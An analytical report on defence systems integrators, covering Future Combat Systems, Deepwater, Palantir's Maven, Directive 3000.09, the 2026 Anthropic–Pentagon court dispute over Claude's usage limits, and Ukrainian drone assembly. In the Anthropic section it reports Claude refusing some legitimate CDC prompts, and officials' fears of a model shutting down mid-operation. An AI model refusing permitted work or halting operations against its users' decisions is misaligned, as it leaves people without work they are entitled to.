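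The Army chose this arrangement partly because it wanted to develop 14 major systems at once in about five and a half years, less time than it usually took to develop one. Its own specialists worked in separate branches, such as armour and artillery, that had a poor record of designing equipment to work together. It also lacked people who understood software and networks, and the programme needed an estimated 63 million lines of code.

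Hiring Boeing did not close that gap in knowledge. The team developing the network had 28 representatives of the lead systems integrator for every Army representative. On the crewed vehicles, which the Army understood better, the ratio was about 15 to 1. A large imbalance is normal when the integrator does most of the work, but some of the people in the Army's count were contractors too, and one official can't check the work of 28 engineers very closely.

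The payment terms made this worse. The contract was worth $17.5 billion, including up to $2.3 billion in fees, and it required Boeing to make its best efforts but not to deliver a working system. Boeing could earn more than 80% of the fees by the critical design review in 2011, before the main demonstrations of whether the machines worked. One milestone, worth about $100 million, required an updated analysis of the force's effectiveness but did not specify how effective the force had to be.

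GAO also faulted the Pentagon's central leadership, which could have provided more detached supervision. The leadership approved the programme in 2003 although all of the critical technologies were immature, and a review planned for 18 months later never took place. By 2006 an independent estimate put the cost at $150.5 billion or more, compared with the Army's original estimate of $77.2 billion, both in 2003 dollars. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations but maintained that the Army's relationship with Boeing was typical of a large programme.

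In April 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, recommended cancelling the crewed vehicles. He doubted that their design reflected the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan, and complained that the fee structure gave the government little leverage over costs. By June, when Francis testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Defense Acquisitions*, 2009), the question was how the Army should modernise instead. The Pentagon formally ended the programme that month.

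### Deepwater and the end of the experiment

The Coast Guard tried something similar with Deepwater, a programme to replace its ageing ships and aircraft. In 2002 it hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to design the new fleet, choose the suppliers and manage the work. The two companies could therefore award themselves much of the work.

The first visible failure was a plan to lengthen old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The converted boats' hulls buckled, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard took all eight out of service. In January 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department, reported on a much larger ship, the National Security Cutter. The inspector general found that the contract gave the companies so much authority that the Coast Guard was reluctant to press them over the design, even though its own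 engineers had warned of structural weaknesses.

Michael DeKort, a Lockheed Martin engineer, exposed some of the problems with the patrol boats. He raised concerns inside the company and then posted a video about them online in 2006. The following year, the inspector general upheld two of his four main complaints, finding that the contractor had left out the low-smoke cables the contract required and had installed outdoor equipment without showing that it could withstand the weather. The inspector general found that the contractor had complied with the contract on the other two. An overseer of integrators may therefore learn more by protecting their engineers than by demanding another report from their managers.

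Congress gradually restricted the use of lead systems integrators. It had already objected to the Army's use of an other transaction agreement for so large a programme, and the Army had replaced it with a conventional contract. In 2006 Congress restricted lead systems integrators from having a financial interest in the individual systems they were to choose. A law of January 2008 required the Pentagon to build a workforce that could do the job itself, and barred it from hiring new lead systems integrators for major systems from October 2010. The Coast Guard began taking back the integrator's role in 2007, and Congress restricted its use of private lead systems integrators in 2010.

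These audits concerned cost, delay and faulty equipment, and don't show that either contractor built a weapon its customer had not wanted. But a buyer that cannot tell whether network software works will also struggle to tell whether it stays within limits on choosing targets. The Army understood the vehicles better than any other part of the programme, yet Gates still cancelled them, so knowledge isn't the whole remedy. The Army also wanted Future Combat Systems to succeed, which gave it a reason to overlook bad news from any source.

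### What an open interface lets a buyer replace

Congress has also tried to make integrators easier to replace. A law passed in 2016 requires major US weapon programmes that start in 2019 or later to use a "modular open systems approach" as far as practicable. The main parts must be separable, and the interfaces between them should follow widely supported standards, so that the government can add, remove or replace parts over the system's life.

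For the patrol robot, the army could publish the dimensions of the gun mount, the voltage and the message format, then buy a better camera from a new supplier without asking the original contractor to redesign anything. It could also replace the gun. The new supplier would still have to show that the combination was safe, because meeting an interface standard doesn't show how recoil will affect a walking robot.

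A shared interface saves a lot of work when there are many products. If 20 products must all exchange data directly, they need up to 190 connections (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and adding another product takes 20 more. With a shared interface, the 20 products need 20 connections and the new product needs one. But every product then depends on that interface, so whoever controls it can decide which products can connect.

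The buyer gains this power only if it controls the standard and employs people who can test new products against it. Otherwise the power tends to pass from the hardware makers to the software supplier. That supplier also becomes harder to replace as soldiers learn its interface, other companies adapt their products to its software, and years of data accumulate in its formats.

RUSI's *Swarming Software's Defence Industrial Implications* discusses this problem for software that directs many drones together. Companies such as Auterion and Shield AI already offer fairly mature products, and Auterion works with Kraken, which builds uncrewed boats. A military could hire one such company and require every drone maker to connect to its software. Each drone maker would do part of the integration, but the software company could see, and perhaps restrict, how drones from many factories work together.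 That makes it a promising control point, at least if it has few enough customers to understand what they are doing.

RUSI would let companies own such software while governments set modular standards and regularly reopen the contracts to competition. It doubts that governments have enough engineers to run the software themselves, and notes that research budgets are politically easy to cut. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues instead that private companies should develop the software layer but the US military should own it, partly so that a chief executive's decision cannot disrupt it.

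Government ownership protects the military when a supplier refuses for bad reasons, such as a pricing dispute, but also when it refuses for good ones. CSIS does not dwell on this drawback, but it matters to an overseer worried about weapons, because an integrator can act as a gatekeeper only if it has something to withhold.

RUSI hopes that open standards will allow manufacturers of civilian goods to switch to making drones in a crisis. But these standards may also make weaponization easier, because they reduce the work needed to turn a civilian machine into part of a weapon system. A government can limit this risk by giving the interface only to approved companies, though this also reduces the competition it wanted.

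### Maven as an integration platform

Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, is probably the clearest current example of integration that involves no vehicle or gun. It gathers battlefield data and identifies targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a "program of record", according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), which cites Reuters. A program of record is an established programme with its own place in the military's long-term budget, rather than an experiment that can lapse when its money runs out.

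Maven takes in data that other organisations collect, and other companies' models analyse some of it. One of those models is Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was by then in dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use it. Palantir combines these components for a military purpose that it knows in general terms. In theory, Palantir is an almost ideal control point because it is a single, well-known company within easy reach of American law and would take time to replace.

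Its power over the rest of the military's software is smaller than the March decision might suggest. CSIS reports that the Navy and Air Force are building their own systems for linking sensors and weapons. The Army has a Maven contract but is also paying Lockheed Martin and Anduril to lead separate teams on another system. Drone makers add more software, such as Anduril's Lattice, which CSIS criticises for solving the problem only for Anduril's own drones. In May 2026 the Army brought big contractors together at Fort Carson, in Colorado, for a "Right to Integrate" event to work on getting their systems to exchange data. The need for such an event suggests that the Army lacks firm control of its interfaces.

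CSIS also points out that Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, and does not yet plan missions or manage thousands of drones at once. Delta, the Ukrainian military's equivalent, does much more of both. Volunteers began it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers, and it now connects many types of drone in a force that uses around 400 types. Ukraine had little existing software to accommodate when it started, so its success doesn't prove that the Pentagon could do the same.

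### When an autonomous weapon needs senior approval

The Pentagon's main rule on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and that senior officials review many autonomous weapons twice.

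Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research official. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

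The table applies the directive to versions of the patrol robot.

| Version of the robot | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Unarmed, chooses its own route | No, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms |
| Armed, but fires only at targets an operator has selected | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| Armed, and selects and fires at people by itself | Yes, before development and again before fielding |
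| Already approved, then given substantially different algorithms, missions or targets | Yes, if the change goes beyond the earlier approval |
| Supervised by an operator, and fires by itself at drones in a sudden attack on a staffed base | No, under an exemption for local defence against objects |

The second and third versions could have identical hardware. The armed robots that US Marine special operators tested in 2024 left the decision to fire to an operator. If an integrator later changed the software to let the robots make that decision, they would become a new autonomous weapon and would need senior approval. The directive therefore covers integration done through a software update, which a rule based on hardware would miss.

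The directive, however, binds the Defense Department, not its contractors. The military service or command that wants the weapon must request the review. Its officials must also document any decision that a weapon is exempt, which leaves another useful record. But they may depend on the integrator to explain what the software does, so the gap in knowledge that hurt Future Combat Systems could easily recur.

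Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it (Breaking Defense, 2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that met the conditions for review, or developers had designed their weapons to avoid meeting them. After the 2023 update, the Pentagon did not answer repeated questions about which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

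It is also unclear how the directive applies to software such as Maven. CSIS argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies, when the decision to strike may soon come from software directing many drones. It would explicitly include that software in the definition. The existing definition is based on what a system does, so a network that picked a target and sent a drone to attack it without an operator would arguably qualify. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them. Clearer wording would matter most for contractors that sell only the software and can plausibly say they don't make weapons.

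The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter how he would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

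Congress may learn of changes before the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must by law notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Another law, summarised by the AI legislation database AGORA, requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons and expected duration.

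In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the review itself into law. The draft would also require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would give the Pentagon's independent testing office more work at a time when the Pentagon was proposing to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon.

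### Does the state make the integrator irrelevant?

An integrator that arms a robot for its own country's army is carrying out government policy. Someone who thinks the robot should not exist disagrees with the government, and asking a contractor to overrule elected leaders may seem pointless or even undemocratic. On this view, the military buyer, the legislature and the courts have more power to change the outcome.

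A contractor that refuses to build a weapon may lose substantial government business. NSPM-11 directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's framework to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). Flow-down clauses, which a buyer can use to restrain its suppliers, could then extend the government's policy to subcontractors and discourage them from objecting.

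The objection is weaker when the integrator helps make the policy. Boeing helped refine the Army's requirements and test the results, so it was doing more than following instructions. Even a contractor with no such role may be the only party that knows about a dangerous fault. It can report that fault, or decline to certify a system that has failed a test, without claiming a veto over national defence.

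Congress has more authority than any contractor, but it tends to act late. It ended the lead-systems-integrator experiment only after the Army had spent years and many billions of dollars. The Pentagon can also sometimes proceed without new legislation. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together, and plans to consult Congress by the end of 2026 about the powers it wants. According to the memo reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. Creating the full command still requires a law, so Congress keeps some leverage.

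Courts usually become involved even later, and they give contractors some protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The last condition gives an integrator a good reason to disclose the dangers it knows about. Lower courts have added that a contractor can lose this protection if the government signed off on the design without really examining it.

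## The dispute over Claude between Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon

Palantir's Maven system relies partly on AI models that other companies make. In 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, refused to drop two limits on what the US military could do with its model, Claude. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and telling contractors to stop using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued, so both sides had to submit emails and technical evidence to judges. That evidence shows in unusual detail how much a component maker can control when its product reaches the user through an integrator.

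### How Claude reached classified systems

Anthropic and Palantir partnered in 2024 to offer Claude to the Pentagon, according to Mathews's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’* (2026). Albergotti's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026) explains that Claude was available for classified work through Palantir's AI platform and Amazon's Top Secret Cloud, which rents the government computing for secret material. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed a direct agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years, but Palantir remained the main channel. "It's our stack that runs the LLMs," Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Mathews, referring to large language models such as Claude.

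Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes who could do what with Claude, based mostly on facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic supplied a special version, Claude Gov, to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. The Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new version with prompts that resembled real tasks before approving it. After that, Anthropic could not change the model, switch it off or read what users typed into it. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything.

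The Pentagon therefore knew how it was using Claude, but Anthropic did not. Palantir was closer to the user than Anthropic because Claude ran inside Palantir's software. It is unclear how much Palantir could see of individual missions.

Anthropic could still influence the model's behaviour before handing it over, but that kind of control is rather blunt, because a model with built-in limits can easily obstruct a legitimate user whose requests look dangerous. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts, which Anthropic and its partners then had to resolve.

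Anthropic's other means of control was its usage policy, which limited what its model could be used for. The policy that Palantir and other partners accepted for Pentagon work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Lin described these limits as "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Boston Dynamics can eventually deactivate a robot by refusing to renew its licence, but Anthropic had no equivalent power over a model it had delivered.

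A usage policy can work if the integrator asks permission first. According to Albergotti, in September 2025 Anthropic turned down contractors who wanted an exception so that federal law enforcement agencies could use its tools for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic could refuse because the contractors had told it the purpose. A developer doesn't have that chance if the integrator doesn't ask or the integrator's customer keeps the mission secret.

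### The question after the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens through Palantir's software, though Albergotti believes it played no meaningful role in the capture. Accounts differ on what happened next.

A senior defence official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. The Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, was alarmed that it might resist such uses, and reported the conversation to the Pentagon. A senior administration official gives a slightly different account in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir to ask whether Claude had been used in the raid, and asked in a way that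 implied disapproval.

Anthropic called the account in Albergotti's Semafor article "false". The company said it had not discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with any industry partner, apart from "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

The court cases did not settle what was said. Lin found that the Pentagon's records did not show whether the Anthropic executive had doubted Claude's abilities or the raid's morality or legality. Nobody identified anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use. Neither side disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. But according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic itself gave the appeals court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir, and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

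Whichever version is right, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later cited the conversation in his case for treating Anthropic as a risk. This is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that component makers will watch how customers use their products. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could find out only from the press or by asking. If asking makes suppliers look disloyal, they will probably ask less, and American liability law already gives them a reason to stay out of their customers' projects.

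### "All lawful uses"

The contract dispute began before the raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform that gives military staff access to several companies' models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar language into every AI services contract.

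Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

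The military had a serious argument. The administration official who spoke to Axios said there was a large grey area around what counted as mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a supplier over each use. Military planners told Albergotti they feared depending on Palantir's software and then losing access to it in the middle of an operation because of another company's rule. The fear had some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. The Pentagon would not want to wait for that approval if missiles were approaching a base.

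The dispute is also about who should decide how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to letting a supplier of "mission-critical" AI reserve control over lawful military uses. Amodei partly agreed, and said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

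Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Albergotti finds this paternalistic. He argues that a fighter jet maker might warn the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but would not demand a promise that no pilot will ever exceed it.

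The comparison works fairly well for reliability but doesn't cover surveillance, where Anthropic worried that Claude might work too well. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. If the law has gaps, a promise to follow it doesn't prevent the surveillance it fails to cover. Similarly, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior approval for many of them but does not ban them. Michael is one of the officials whose approval it requires.

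Karp told Mathews that the Pentagon was not planning to use these products domestically. If he was right, keeping or dropping the surveillance limit would have made little difference to the military or Anthropic in the short term. The two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide whether to allow domestic use if those plans changed.

### What the designation required of contractors

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, that ban would have stopped a company that made army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later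 conceded that no law gave Hegseth the power to impose it.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor on national security systems. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its branches to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with the defence industry. By April, as MeriTalk explained, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. So Palantir could still offer Claude to a commercial customer.

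Michael's four-page memorandum, the main justification for the designation, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic showed in court that it had no access to deployed models, the government stopped relying on this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Michael also undercut his own warning on 4 March, the day after the designation, when he emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here."

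The designation also affected companies outside the dispute. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

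An army that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else. This is harder when it buys through an integrator, because the unwanted component may be inside another company's product. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem, and that ordinary rules already appeared to cover it. Her example was a rule that restricts subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred, but it exempts off-the-shelf commercial items, so it might not have covered every version of Claude. The Pentagon may therefore have lacked a power it needed, even if its response was disproportionate.

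### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, which had to be challenged in different courts. Lin heard the challenge to his use of section 3252, a defence procurement law, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The challenge to his use of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September.

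| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Must there be a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to be heard first? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
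| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress meant covert acts such as inserting malicious code, and that a company arguing openly about its terms does not fit this definition. The Pentagon had also failed to explain why it could not use less intrusive measures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process. She set aside the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, but the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

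The 2018 act is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" its use. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On this reading, Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". He was more concerned about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

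Anthropic cannot access deployed models, but this did not change the majority's mind. Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the majority said the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is reasonable, since an army that never updated its models would soon fall behind. But the Pentagon tests each version before deploying it, and Lin found no evidence that the tests would miss tampering.

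The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than inquire into every possible use of Claude by each prime contractor. A more selective rule would have required the Pentagon to learn exactly where its integrators had used Claude and for what, which would have taken longer than excluding it everywhere.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, because it appears in the act alongside words such as "sabotage". A contractor that openly enforces its terms is not engaging in such conduct. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

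Her warning could apply beyond AI models. If the majority is right, a company that sells the military any covered software and can enforce limits on its use might count as a risk, even if it is honest about those limits. A robot maker that can withhold a licence, as Boston Dynamics can, might also count as one if the act covers the robot's software. Suppliers to the Pentagon could then face legal risk for using technical locks that let them enforce their terms.

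The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because the judges looked at largely the same events and disagreed about what had caused the designation. Lin relied heavily on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and on Michael's complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press. The D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and its exclusion, as Bot Mutiny reports. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be partly true.

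On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, therefore predicted on 20 November that it would probably take this one. As of early December the court does not appear to have decided, so the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means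 For Gov't Contractors* have advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the designation requires.

### How easily Palantir could switch models

Anthropic's bargaining power depended on how hard Claude was to replace. After talking to people at Palantir, Albergotti estimated that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a customised Palantir application. He does not say whether this is a share of the code, the functions or something else, and people at Palantir had a reason to emphasise the company's contribution. But the estimate fits his description of the models as making the software easier to use and helping with some kinds of data analysis.

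If the estimate is roughly right, the integrator does most of the work, as the integrator claim predicts. But the model may still be hard to replace. Batteries are a small part of a drone, yet Skydio had to ration them when it lost its only supplier. A different model may also respond differently to the same instructions, so the integrator has to retest whatever depends on the model.

Replacing Claude seems to have been possible, but it would take time. The official who criticised Anthropic to Axios admitted that a quick replacement would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Trump and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the change. Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reports that Karp said on 12 March that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic and would "probably be integrated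 with other large language models", but he did not say when. There seems to be no public account of how long the switch took or whether the military lost anything by it.

The Pentagon's other suppliers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had already agreed to lift the restrictions that apply to ordinary users for its unclassified work, and the official claimed that one of them had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified work too. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of uses the company opposed but, like the robot makers' pledge, could only delay a buyer in finding an alternative.

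### Supplier, integrator and buyer

Anthropic scores well on some of the five tests of a control point. It was one of very few companies with a model good enough for the work, and a regulator could easily find it. It scores badly on knowing the purpose, because it could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude. Its greatest influence came from supplying the next version of Claude. A motor maker loses most of its influence once the motor is in a drone, but AI models go out of date so quickly that the customer needs the developer again within months. This dependence might make a model developer a useful control point, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated it as part of the risk, which helped the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

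Palantir was better placed to act as a gatekeeper, but its case shows that an integrator in a good position to restrain a buyer may not want to. Palantir knew the customer and ran the software, and it could probably have changed models more easily than the Pentagon could have changed Palantir. According to Albergotti, though, Palantir on principle does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. Karp told Mathews that he would welcome limits on domestic uses, perhaps from a consortium of technology companies, but that the Pentagon should have "wide license" in war. If the officials' account of the Maduro conversation is right, the warning Palantir did pass on was about its supplier.

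The Pentagon had the most power, partly because it could order other companies to remove Claude from their products. A private customer that disliked Anthropic's terms could have gone to a competitor, but could not have given such an order. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a model developer would fare against a private security firm or a workshop, where the government might well take the developer's side.

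Even the Pentagon did not want to do without Anthropic altogether. In April, while the designation was in dispute, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. Lin also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. A supplier with a scarce product can apparently keep some leverage even after the government calls it a danger.

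The dispute also leaves the usage policy largely untested. The court record contains no finding that the Pentagon broke either of Anthropic's two limits, or that either limit stopped a mission. The Pentagon may have obeyed the limits, or it may have had no occasion to do anything they prohibited. Anthropic could not see enough of how the military used Claude to know which was true.

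## Drone assemblers, from licensed factories to home workshops

The drone trade is a harder test case than defence contracting for the claim that systems integrators are a control point. The Pentagon could order its contractors to stop using Claude because it already knew who they were, but nobody has a complete list of the people who assemble small drones. Some run factories with hundreds of workers, while others are soldiers with a workbench near the front or hobbyists in a spare room, and they all buy much the same parts.

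### From bought parts to the front line

An FPV drone has a frame, motors, propellers, a battery, a camera, a flight controller and radio links for control and video. The assembler buys most of these parts, fits them together, loads the flight software and checks that the drone flies. If the drone is meant for an attack, someone also has to add an explosive payload, often later and somewhere else.

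Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal* describes this trade in Ukraine, based on a poll of 30 manufacturers of drones, ground robots and jamming equipment and on 13 long interviews. Sixteen of the 30 companies made frames or hulls, 14 wrote software, nine made batteries and six made payloads. All but one imported parts from China.

Many of the parts that companies count as Ukrainian are themselves assemblies. A workshop typically builds a battery pack from imported cells, and a flight controller may combine European and Japanese chips with a circuit board from China. In *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry*, Savchii and Schönborn (2026) estimate that Ukrainian companies supply 85% of the frames in the country's uncrewed systems, but only 25% of the flight and speed controllers and 12% of the motors.

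Ukraine's dependence on Chinese drone parts is falling, though it is hard to tell how fast. According to customs data in *Building the Arsenal*, China's share of imported drone parts by value fell from nearly 90% in early 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025, and most of the rest came from EU suppliers. But Ukrainian companies also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, so the actual drop may be smaller.

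An assembler close to the front can also redesign a drone quickly. Snake Island Institute reports that local manufacturers can test a design change at the front within a few days, whereas a ready-made replacement from China would take weeks or months. Tollast reports that some Western companies missed these rapid changes because they did not work closely with Ukrainian drone pilots. A pilot might need a different antenna immediately, but a supplier abroad could take months to deliver it.

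Military units are often the last integrators. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Catarina Buchatskiy of the Snake Island Institute explains that many manufacturers send finished drones to units that take them apart and rebuild them. Soldiers almost always replace the video transmitter, because manufacturers cannot predict which radio frequencies will work when the drone arrives. They also change the payload attachments to suit the mission. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues report that military workshops adapt their drones every week to counter Russian jamming.

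Buchatskiy also edited the institute's reports, so these accounts are not independent. But *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, describes the same practice. It adds that some brigades build drones from parts for their own use, and that this production is "statistically invisible" because nobody sells the drones.

Factory staff usually know they are building weapons, because their customers are soldiers. Only the military unit that uses the drones knows their targets and final configuration. An overseer inspecting the factory would see the drones as shipped, but the unit may change them before flight.

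### Counting the assemblers

Estimates of the number of Ukrainian drone companies differ by a factor of more than three. KSE Institute counts at least 150 active in 2025, while Savchii and Schönborn estimate that about 500 companies make aerial systems. Company registrations fit the higher figure better. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute, found 463 new aircraft-making companies between the start of 2022 and April 2025, nearly all in the drone business. Some of these companies may never have delivered a drone, which could explain part of the gap.

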